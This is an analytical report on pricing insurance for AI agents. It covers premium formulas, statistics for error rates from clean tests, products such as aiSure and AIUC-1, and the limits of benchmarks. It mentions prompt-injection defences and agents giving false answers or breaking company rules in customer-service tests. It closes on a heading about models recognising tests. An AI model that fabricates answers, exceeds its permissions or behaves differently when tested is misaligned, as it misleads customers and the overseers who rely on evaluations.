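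The system specification term covers features that probably affect risk but whose effect is hard to measure. Insurers also use it to give discounts for safeguards. For example, a technique called CaMeL defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. CaMeL keeps the agent's instructions separate from the data it handles, which gives a firm guarantee against some attacks. Other defences try to recognise suspicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to reflect this difference in premiums. They point out that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

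The sector term would make an agent at a bank cost more to insure than the same agent managing a shop's inventory, because a bank's errors can involve regulators and cause market losses. Trout and colleagues believe accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly.

### Problems with the formula

The formula treats its terms as separate, but several overlap, so the same factor can be counted twice. Suppose a filter stops half of an agent's costly errors. A performance evaluation run with the filter on will already show half as many errors, which halves the probability term. If the underwriter then gives a 20% discount for the filter, the policyholder pays 40% of the original price for 50% of the original risk. The sector term can cause the same mistake, since an average cost taken from brokers' past claims already reflects how expensive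 brokers' errors are. An underwriter could avoid this by giving discounts only for things the test didn't capture, such as a proven ability to restore an earlier version of the agent.

Trout and colleagues' formula also leaves out expenses. Actuaries normally add fixed costs to the expected loss, then divide by one minus the combined share of the premium that goes to profit, commission and other variable costs. In an invented example with an expected loss of $50,000 and a 10% profit margin, the formula gives a premium of about $55,600 before any adjustments. If testing costs $5,000 and variable costs take 25% of the premium, the insurer has to charge about $84,600 to make the same margin. Testing takes up a larger share of the premium on small policies, because a thorough test of a small company's agent can cost as much as a test of a large company's.

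The most serious problem is that applying the accumulation loading as a multiplier makes the charge for a shared fault proportional to each policyholder's ordinary expected losses. Suppose two businesses use the same model. One has expected losses of $10,000 a year, and the other, with a better-designed agent, has $1,000. A 10% loading charges them $1,000 and $100, but a fault in the model that defeats both designs could cause them the same loss. Adding a separate amount to the premium, based on the model a business uses and its policy limit, would fit the risk better.

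These problems can all be fixed without discarding the approach, and a schematic formula can leave things out. The probability term is harder to fix because the failures that matter to an insurer may be too rare to show up in testing.

### What a clean test can prove

In this example, which uses invented figures, a travel company's AI agent handles 500,000 conversations a year. It occasionally makes errors that cost $2,000 each, such as confirming a booking that doesn't exist. Before offering cover, the insurer has the agent tested on 3,000 realistic conversations, and it makes no such errors.

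The true error rate can be above zero even when a test finds no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that n conversations contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians treat a rate as reasonably compatible with a clean test if it gives that result at least a 5% chance. To find the highest such rate, they set (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solve for p. The answer is very close to 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations, it gives 0.1%, or one error in 1,000.

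At one error in 1,000, the travel company would have 500 costly errors a year, for a total of $1 million. Larger tests bring the bound down:

| Conversations tested, all without error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | $1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | $100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | $1,000 |

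If the agent had made one error in the 3,000 conversations, the bound would have risen by more than half, to about 790 errors a year.

The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, but the formula requires an average. To estimate one from a test with no errors, the underwriter has to assume how likely different error rates were before the test. If the underwriter considers all rates equally likely beforehand, the average after the test is about one in 3,000, which means 167 errors and $333,000 a year. An underwriter who had seen many similar agents perform well would consider low rates more likely from the start and arrive at a lower average. Two competent underwriters could therefore quote very different prices from the same test.

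The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, that they are independent of each other, and that graders catch every costly error. These assumptions are easy to break. A tester who writes 500 scripts and has a model reword each one 600 times has 300,000 conversations, but may learn little more than the 500 scripts alone would show. If graders miss one costly error in five, the bound for 3,000 conversations in which they found no costly errors rises from 500 errors a year to 625.

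Testers can run far fewer tests by concentrating on the conversations that could go badly wrong. Suppose the travel company's agent can cause a $2,000 loss only when it changes a booking, which it does in one conversation out of 100, or 5,000 times a year. A clean test of 3,000 booking changes puts the error rate for those changes below one in 1,000, which means at most five errors and $10,000 in losses a year. A clean test of 300,000 ordinary conversations would give the same bound. The shortcut works only if the other 99% of conversations are harmless, which is easier to establish if the agent's permissions stop it from changing bookings in any other way.

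### From errors to claims

Insurers pay only when an error leads to a claim, and most errors probably don't. The customer may not notice, or the company may apologise and put things right. If one costly error in 20 becomes a claim, the 500 errors that the smallest test can't rule out would lead to 25 claims and cost the insurer $50,000 a year. If one in five does, the cost would be $200,000.

This share affects the price just as much as the error rate, but running the agent through more conversations won't reveal it. The underwriter could estimate it from the company's complaints records, or from what happens when human employees make the same mistakes. The share also depends on the courts. In its 2024 white paper *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re expects class actions to be the norm when several companies use a discriminatory model on consumers. Thousands of errors, each too small to sue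 over, could then produce one very large claim.

Once the policy has run for a while, the insurer will have actual claims to compare with its estimate. Actuaries combine two such sources by credibility weighting:

new estimate = Z × claims record + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate

Z is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of experience, measured here in conversations. A common formula is Z = n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of conversations so far and k is the number at which the claims record should get the same weight as the earlier estimate.

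Suppose the travel company's insurer estimates from its tests that there will be 25 claims a year, and sets k at one million conversations. In the first year there are only five claims. Z is 500,000 ÷ 1,500,000, or one-third, so the new estimate is about 18 claims. If there are five again in the second year, Z rises to one-half and the estimate falls to 15. The premium would come down gradually as evidence accumulates.

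AI agents complicate this in two ways. First, if the travel company moves to a new model after the first year, that year's claims come from a different agent and should count for less. If the model changes often, n may never grow large, and the tests would keep most of the weight. Second, the insurer has to choose k, which should be larger the better tests predict claims. Measuring how well they do requires a portfolio of policies with both test scores and claims, so for now k is a guess.

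### Cover for the error itself

Insurers often underwrite AI policies using simulations that test how likely errors are, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The products differ a great deal in how they use the results. Policy wording is generally not available, so outsiders have to work largely from marketing. Leung and colleagues relied on public materials for this reason when they classified 26 AI insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They warn that a stricter standard of evidence would have left substantially fewer risks classed as expressly covered.

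Munich Re's aiSure, the longest-running of these products, began in 2018 with a fraud-detection model. The basic version backs a seller's performance guarantee. For example, if a company guarantees that its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions and it catches fewer, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses. Another version covers businesses that use AI in their own operations, such as a carmaker that relies on it for final quality checks.

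Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. The reinsurer first examines how the developer built the model and what could go wrong, for example because the training data is unrepresentative. It then uses records of the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. Emerj adds that Munich Re tries to estimate the full probability distribution of the chosen performance measure and uses it to set the guaranteed threshold. A model that catches 99.5% of fraud every month is safer to insure with a 99% guarantee than one that averages 99.5% but varies between 98% and 100%.

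In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*, Berger explains that the policy can pay either for each error or when an error rate crosses a set threshold, whatever the cause. No one has to sue for the policy to pay. The Royal Gazette describes a version sold with Mosaic Insurance that offers up to €15 million in cover and sets a separate accuracy target for each policyholder.

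With this design, the underwriter doesn't need to estimate how many errors become claims. The policy pays when the error rate is too high, so the underwriter's test measures nearly the same thing that the policy insures. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-severity events, whose frequency is also the easiest to estimate from a sample.

The main remaining danger is that real inputs stop resembling the test data. According to Berger, the AI losses Munich Re had seen came from chance or a change in the underlying data, not really from mistakes by the data scientists. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) divide such changes into two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a fraud detector trained on card payments starts to receive more bank transfers. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when fraudsters begin to imitate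 what used to be normal spending. A test on last year's transactions would not reveal either kind of change.

Munich Re's research tries to estimate errors without strong assumptions about their pattern. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023), one of two papers the reinsurer cites, covers models that predict a number, such as a price or a temperature. It criticises an earlier method for producing estimates that vary too much and aren't reliably cautious. Insurers want cautious estimates because underestimating the error makes the premium too low.

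A conversation with a customer is harder to assess because there is often no single correct answer to compare with the agent's answer. Munich Re's white paper therefore sets conditions for insuring generative AI. The test must cover one specified task, the developer must define which inputs the system accepts, and everyone must agree in advance on what counts as a hallucination. The test data must cover the full range of those inputs, or at least a representative sample. An AI agent that only changes travel bookings could probably meet these conditions, but a general-purpose assistant could not.

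When the product runs on another company's foundation model, Munich Re also wants to be able to adjust the threshold or the price, or pause the cover, if that model gets worse. This protects the reinsurer against a fault that affects many policyholders, but the buyer's cover could stop just when errors become more likely.

For privacy, the white paper suggests simulating a large number of attacks and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. But that estimate also requires separate data on how often criminals attack, which the method leaves out. If 2% of simulated attacks succeed, the expected number of breaches is 20 a year for a system that faces 1,000 similar attacks and zero for a system that faces none.

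### Cover for lawsuits

To price liability cover, an insurer has to estimate the risk of a lawsuit from test results. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters (2025) that his company can "project out the probability of that model failing" without years of claims data. According to Armilla's profile at Lloyd's, this ability is based on model evaluations and audits. In *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*, Armilla also offers to use results from other firms' testing and monitoring software in its underwriting, and suggests that strong governance can lower premiums.

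Armilla's policy pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI system fails to perform as intended and causes damage, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. FF News lists hallucinations, "measurable underperformance" and an agent's improper use of tools among the covered failures. Unlike the version of aiSure that covers a business's own operations, Armilla's policy requires a third party to lose money, so it wouldn't pay for a drop in accuracy that nobody outside the business notices.

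AIUC combines its insurance with a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps a business fix gaps in its safeguards, then tests the agent for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. An audit follows. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months and technical tests take place at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the same interval for testing. An insurer that gets new results every quarter can react to a new model or a new kind of attack before the policy year ends. Trout and colleagues suggest that policyholders should have time to fix faults between rounds of testing, and that those who don't fix them should face higher premiums or lose their cover.

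A certificate alone is a poor basis for a price, because an agent that barely passes gets the same certificate as one that passes easily. The failure rates behind the certificate are more useful. But hostile tests measure how an agent handles attacks, so an underwriter can't directly use their failure rate as the probability of failure in ordinary conversations.

In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared its work to car safety, where independent bodies, rather than Toyota, run the crash tests on Toyota's cars. AIUC is independent of the companies whose agents it tests, but it also sells them insurance. In the United States, car insurers jointly fund an institute that runs crash tests, so no single insurer's sales depend on the results. AIUC-1 would be closer to that model if competing insurers shared control of the tests.

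Testudo starts with lawsuits, using software that scans American litigation for the sources of liability. Reinsurance News reports that the software also compiles regulatory developments and incidents. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told S&P Global that the company can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" about the model provider, the business, and how the business uses the model. Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo, describes a policy that pays legal costs and damages when outsiders make claims over AI-generated outputs.

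Lawsuits are much closer than test scores to what Testudo insures, and they include legal fees and court awards. But they arrive late and, like the incident databases, provide little information about how much use produced them. Atrium cites Testudo's figure that litigation over generative AI is growing by 137% a year, but wider use could account for much of that. Two businesses in the same industry that use the same model might also get similar quotes even if one had far better safeguards, because a lawsuit database wouldn't show the difference.

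Most of the market doesn't use test results to set premiums. Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers on emerging risks, reports in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that technology companies can buy ordinary errors-and-omissions cover with an AI extension from insurers such as Hiscox and Hartford, with no assessment of how their models behave. The insurers set the price from revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software. Two otherwise similar companies would therefore pay the same premium even if one's agent failed ten times as often as the other's, until those failures led to claims.

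### What rating schedules had that AI scores lack

Trout and colleagues hope for a standard score for AI agents, like the one ISO gives towns for their ability to put out fires. ISO also scores how well communities adopt and enforce up-to-date building codes, using more than 1,200 data points. Insurers charge less for property in places that score well on either measure.

An AI score might combine stress test results with how up to date the guardrails are, how well the business monitors its agents and how well it is run. The business could then see in advance which improvements would reduce its premium, as a town can when it considers a new fire station.

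Trout and colleagues write that property discounts exist "because the schedules work", and cite a National Institute of Building Sciences finding that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 it costs. This is good evidence for the codes but weaker evidence for the schedules, because it doesn't show that places with higher scores have lower claims. A property insurer can check that against its own claims, though, and change the discount if badly scored towns have no more claims than others.

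Property insurers also have time to make such corrections. A town's water mains and fire stations change little from year to year, so an insurer can learn something about the current score from a few years of claims. An AI agent may have a new model and new tools within months. A score for agents would therefore need an expiry date, and its designers would have to choose features whose effect on claims is likely to stay the same when the model changes, such as whether an employee approves payments.

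### The missing link between tests and claims

Proeve's main objection applies to every liability product that relies on tests. He argues that an underwriter needs a measurable signal from an AI system that correlates with how often losses occur, corresponds to an expected severity, and can be modelled across a portfolio. He has not seen a public demonstration of such a signal. He contrasts AI scores with the weather-station readings that trigger some storm and drought insurance. Unlike those readings, which are the same whoever looks at them, a hallucination rate changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using the model.

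Researchers have proposed theoretical ways to connect test results to premiums. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) presents what it calls the first quantitative framework for estimating a model's liability risk from its predictive performance. If an insurer knows how often a model makes each kind of mistake and what each costs, it can calculate the expected liability and how changing the way the model is used would reduce it. But the calculation takes the cost and legal consequences of each mistake as inputs, and somebody still has to check the result against claims.

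Trout and colleagues argue that tests have two advantages over claims records. First, they assess the actual system, whereas an industry average would hide the difference between a well-guarded agent and a poorly guarded one using the same model. Second, they are current, whereas by the time an insurer has collected several years of claims, its policyholders will be using other models.

This is a good argument against waiting for claims data, and for using tests rather than revenue to rank two similar agents. But it doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. A fresh test of one company's agent might count spelling mistakes accurately and still be useless for predicting lawsuits. Hallucinations are more relevant than spelling mistakes, but nobody has shown whether halving the hallucination rate would halve the claims.

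Trout and colleagues also draw on cyber insurance, where some insurers test their policyholders' security and help them improve it. They compare the quarter of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups with the lowest loss ratios to the quarter with the highest. The gap between them widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful underwriting reduces claims, but sorting insurers by loss ratio would produce a gap even if the differences were due to luck. A German survey gives more direct support. Cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, though insurers may have chosen safer customers.

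A proper study for AI would record each agent's test score when its policy begins and then count the claims. The earlier pool of 1,000 retailers, which expects 200 claims a year, would be large enough to detect a big difference between the half with better scores and the half with worse ones. If the worse half has twice as many claims, the split will be about 133 to 67, which is far too wide a gap to be chance. If the better half has only 10% fewer claims, the split will be about 105 to 95, and a single year of data won't distinguish that from luck. The models will have changed by the end of the year, but the study would still show whether that way of testing predicts claims.

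Few insurers, if any, are likely to have 1,000 comparable policies yet. Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as "immaterial", and claims are still sparse. The rule of three applies to policies as well as conversations, so a record without claims is limited evidence of low risk. Proeve reports that Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems. If an insurer had covered 500 such systems for a year without a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as 0.6% a year. For a policy with a $25 million limit, the expected loss could then be up to $150,000 a year if each claim used the full limit.

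Insurers can check, without waiting for lawsuits, whether an agent makes errors as often in real use as it did in the test. The travel company's insurer could have people review a random sample of real conversations each quarter and compare the error rate with the one from the test. If the real rate is five times the test rate, the premium is too low.

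## What benchmark scores say about losses

The travel company's insurer can compare its test results with real conversations because both come from the same agent. A benchmark score comes from different tasks and often from different software, so an underwriter has to decide whether it helps predict the claims a policy would pay.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies validity, a concept psychologists have long used to assess personality tests, to language model benchmarks. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or safety. It has predictive validity if its score predicts later performance. An exam can measure knowledge of road signs perfectly and still predict crashes poorly. A score supports a premium only if it predicts the failure the policy covers, in the setting where the policyholder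 uses the system.

### From a score to a loss

An underwriter who prices from a benchmark score relies on five assumptions:

1. **Tasks.** The benchmark's tasks resemble the work in which the insured failure would happen.
2. **Scoring.** The scoring rule marks an answer wrong when it could lead to a claim, and right when it couldn't.
3. **Software.** The tester ran the model with tools, memory and instructions like the policyholder's.
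4. **Conditions of use.** The agent behaves with real customers, day after day, as it did in the test.
5. **Cost.** Errors that count equally in the score cost about the same.

The assumption about cost fails most easily. Suppose the travel company is choosing between two models, and a benchmark tests both on 900 customer enquiries and 100 booking changes. A wrong answer to an enquiry costs $5 on average, and a wrong booking change costs $2,000. All the figures are invented.

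| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 900 enquiries | 10 | 48 |
| Errors in 100 booking changes | 20 | 2 |
| Benchmark score | 97% | 95% |
| Cost of the errors | $40,050 | $4,240 |

Model A has the higher score but causes more than nine times the loss. If the company's agent could only answer enquiries, though, Model A would be the better risk, because it gets about a fifth as many wrong. An underwriter could work this out from results broken down by type of task, but not from the average score.

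### What the tasks measure

Few benchmarks use tasks that resemble insured work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. More than a quarter drew at least partly on whatever material was easy to get, which can bias the results. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models do worse.

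53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point gap between models is due to chance.

These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and two people who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers now advertise.

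In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same property rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. The rankings mostly agreed for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. For bias, refusal of harmful requests, and detection of unsafe content, the correlations between benchmarks were often weak and sometimes close to zero or negative. An underwriter who asks for a model's "bias score" could therefore get a good or a bad one depending on which benchmark the applicant picks.

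The grading method sometimes affected a benchmark's rankings more than the subject did. Benchmarks that use another language model to grade the answers tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were supposed to measure.

BBQ, one of the weaker benchmarks, matters to anyone insuring against discrimination because it is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. If a hiring tool is built on a model with a high BBQ score, that score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

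Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several distinct things. If it does, the underwriter needs the benchmark for the kind of bias that could lead to a claim, and can't identify it from the label.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

Even well-chosen tasks produce misleading scores if the grading is wrong. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and automated tests check whether each change works. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for an older benchmark that had leaked into training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), but withdrew the recommendation in July.

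OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That figure covers only tasks that are too vague or have tests that are too narrow, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

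Some faults make models look worse than they are, because the tests require details missing from the task description. Others make models look better than they are, because the tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes. An insurer should worry more about the second kind, since incomplete work that looks finished is a likely source of claims. The engineers picked tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share the AI agents found.

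The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Mathematics has clearer right answers, but its benchmarks have errors too. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. According to Epoch posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, models' scores rose but their rankings stayed broadly the same.

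That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help much in setting a premium, which depends on the error rate itself. If half of an agent's apparent errors come from a faulty answer key, an insurer that counts them all will estimate twice the true error rate.

τ-bench, the benchmark closest to the travel company's business, had the same problem. It simulates customer service, with an agent that talks to customers, issues refunds and changes bookings. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only the other 26. Agents were significantly more accurate on these than on the full set.

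### Scores near the ceiling

When a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum, their scores do little to separate good risks from bad ones. Gallagher Re raised this problem in June 2026. Its examples, as reported by Risk & Insurance, were scores of about 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and about 98% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, a programming test.

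Models have since scored at or near the maximum on much harder tests too. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest part, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

Insurers want to know how often an agent fails, and saturated benchmarks are usually too small to show this. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on the 41 private problems would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7%. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks and one that fails once in a million would probably both get full marks or close to it, although the first fails 10,000 times as often.

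When a benchmark saturates, designers write harder questions. These separate the models again, but they can make the test less like the insured work. For example, few policyholders will be sued over an agent's mistakes in research-level mathematics.

### The software around the model

A model needs software around it to do a task. This software, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next.

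Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, show how much the harness can affect a score. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the day of the model's launch. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests.

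Astra's reasoning effort made much less difference to its score with OpenAI's features on. Even with effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. Other companies' models can gain as much. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

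Both of Astra's scores are genuine. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other harness to see how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. A widely shared comparison, which TNW admits it also published, mixed the two by setting Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, where Astra scored 62.7%.

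The travel company's agent runs on neither harness. If its engineers wrote a crude memory system, the agent might lose track of a customer's cancellation halfway through a conversation, even if the model retains information well in other harnesses. An underwriter can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from the published score, because nobody knows the size or even the direction of the difference until someone tests the company's own system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents also change with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge that grades them.

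### Capability and reliability

A benchmark usually gives a model one attempt at each task. This measures capability, or what the model can do, but a deployed agent has to do the same job thousands of times for customers who phrase their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define reliability separately. It has three main parts:

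- **Consistency:** the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** it still works when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrives in another format.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

The consistency measure can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. For each task, it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other solves each task in 80% of attempts, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The insurer could require the policyholder to keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but the second agent could fail any task, including one it solved in testing.

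Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions, and real customers phrase the same request differently all the time.

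Newer models stated confidence levels that were closer to their average success rates. On GAIA, though, they were not noticeably better than older models at telling their own successes from their failures. If a policyholder lets its agent decide which cases to pass to an employee, the agent may therefore keep cases it is about to get wrong.

Trout and colleagues cite this research when they warn that insurability is "trending the wrong way", but it only partly supports that warning. The reliability scores are designed to exclude accuracy, so the failure rate can fall even when the scores stay flat. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, it will produce about half as many possible claims on the same work, even if the remaining failures are just as erratic. Losses could still rise if businesses respond to better accuracy by removing the employees who used to check the agent, or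 by giving it decisions where mistakes cost more.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety separately from the other three parts, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible damage in the remaining 1%. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, just as insurers multiply frequency by severity. On τ-bench the rules covered unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity checks and attempts to get around company policy. The newest models broke them much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

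The severity scale is too narrow for pricing. A violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst weighs only four times as much as the mildest, but a leaked customer database might cost thousands of times as much as a wrong baggage fee. An insurer could keep the method and replace the weights with dollar amounts. It would also want to check the judgments, since a language model decided what counted as a violation. Because the study used only one harness for each benchmark, the insurer would also want to repeat the test on the policyholder's own system.

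### Counting false answers

Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. The difference matters to an insurer because a customer who acts on a false answer may have a claim, while one who hears "I don't know" may just be annoyed.

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis designed a benchmark that separates the two. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The Omniscience Index is then:

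index = 100 × (correct answers − false answers) ÷ all questions

A model that gives more false answers than correct ones scores below zero. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of false answers among the remaining questions. An insurer would want the share of false answers among all questions, which is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't get right. The table gives this figure for two models from the original paper and for GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in April.

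| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 57% | 86% | 37 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it also gave more than twice as many false answers. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer false answers, because there were fewer questions it couldn't answer correctly.

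The index isn't quite what an insurer needs either. GPT-5 scores about −10 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about −6, which looks like a small difference because correct answers offset most of GPT-5's false ones. An insurer's claims don't shrink in the same way, since a customer who got a false answer can sue no matter how many others got a correct one. A good score or a low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model is useful. A model that declines every question scores zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36. The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

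Insurers can't use any of these rates directly to set a premium. The questions require expert knowledge, and the model has to answer them without documents or search tools, whereas a travel agent's software can look up the fare rules. By September, GPT-6 Astra's rate on this benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's launch page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on the company's own test. TNW reports that the figure changed to 2% later that day and then went back to 4.2%. An insurer that multiplied this rate by its exposure would have roughly halved its expected loss and then doubled it again, even though the model hadn't changed. Two Stanford researchers found that OpenAI's documentation didn't give the number of questions in the test, so nobody outside the company could calculate a margin of error.

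Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on a set of factual questions 10% of the weight in the firm's Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination 5%. Buyers who look only at the headline ranking will therefore learn little about how often a model gives false answers, so an underwriter should ask for the separate results.

### What more informative tests cost

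Better measurement usually takes more runs. The method of Rabanser and colleagues requires about a dozen runs per task, counting repeats, rewordings and faults, while an ordinary benchmark needs one. Long tasks are expensive to run even once. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on the run that produced Astra's 62.7% and about $19,000 on the run that produced 99.9%. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis paid an average of $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

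At Astra's rate, the travel company's test of 3,000 conversations would cost nearly $10,000. A conversation about a booking should be much cheaper than those tasks, but even at 10 cents each, a test of 300,000 conversations would cost $30,000. That is three times the annual loss that would still be possible if the test found no failures.

### Where benchmarks earn their place

Published benchmark results are free and cover far more models than an insurer could test itself. Global Reinsurance reports that even Gallagher Re accepts their use for comparing models under controlled conditions. The FrontierMath correction supports that use, since the model rankings held up despite errors in two-fifths of the problems.

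Comparing models' benchmark scores is enough to decide which agents to examine first. An insurer that covers 1,000 retailers can't examine every agent closely, but it can start with those that pay refunds without an employee's approval and run on models that often give false answers. An underwriter can also use benchmarks to make an initial estimate of an agent's error rate before testing it. The same model's results on corrected customer-service tasks are a better starting point than assuming that every error rate is equally likely.

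If a policyholder switches during the policy year to a model that gives far more false answers than its predecessor, the insurer can ask for a new test before claims arrive. Both models have to be scored on the same version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis has changed the make-up of its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, so a drop between two editions may come from new questions rather than a worse model.

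Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the standardised data needed to track fairness and privacy over time does not exist. An insurer covering discrimination by hiring tools or leaks of personal data would have to collect its own data by running the same test on its policyholders' systems every year.

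## Contaminated tests and models that recognise a test

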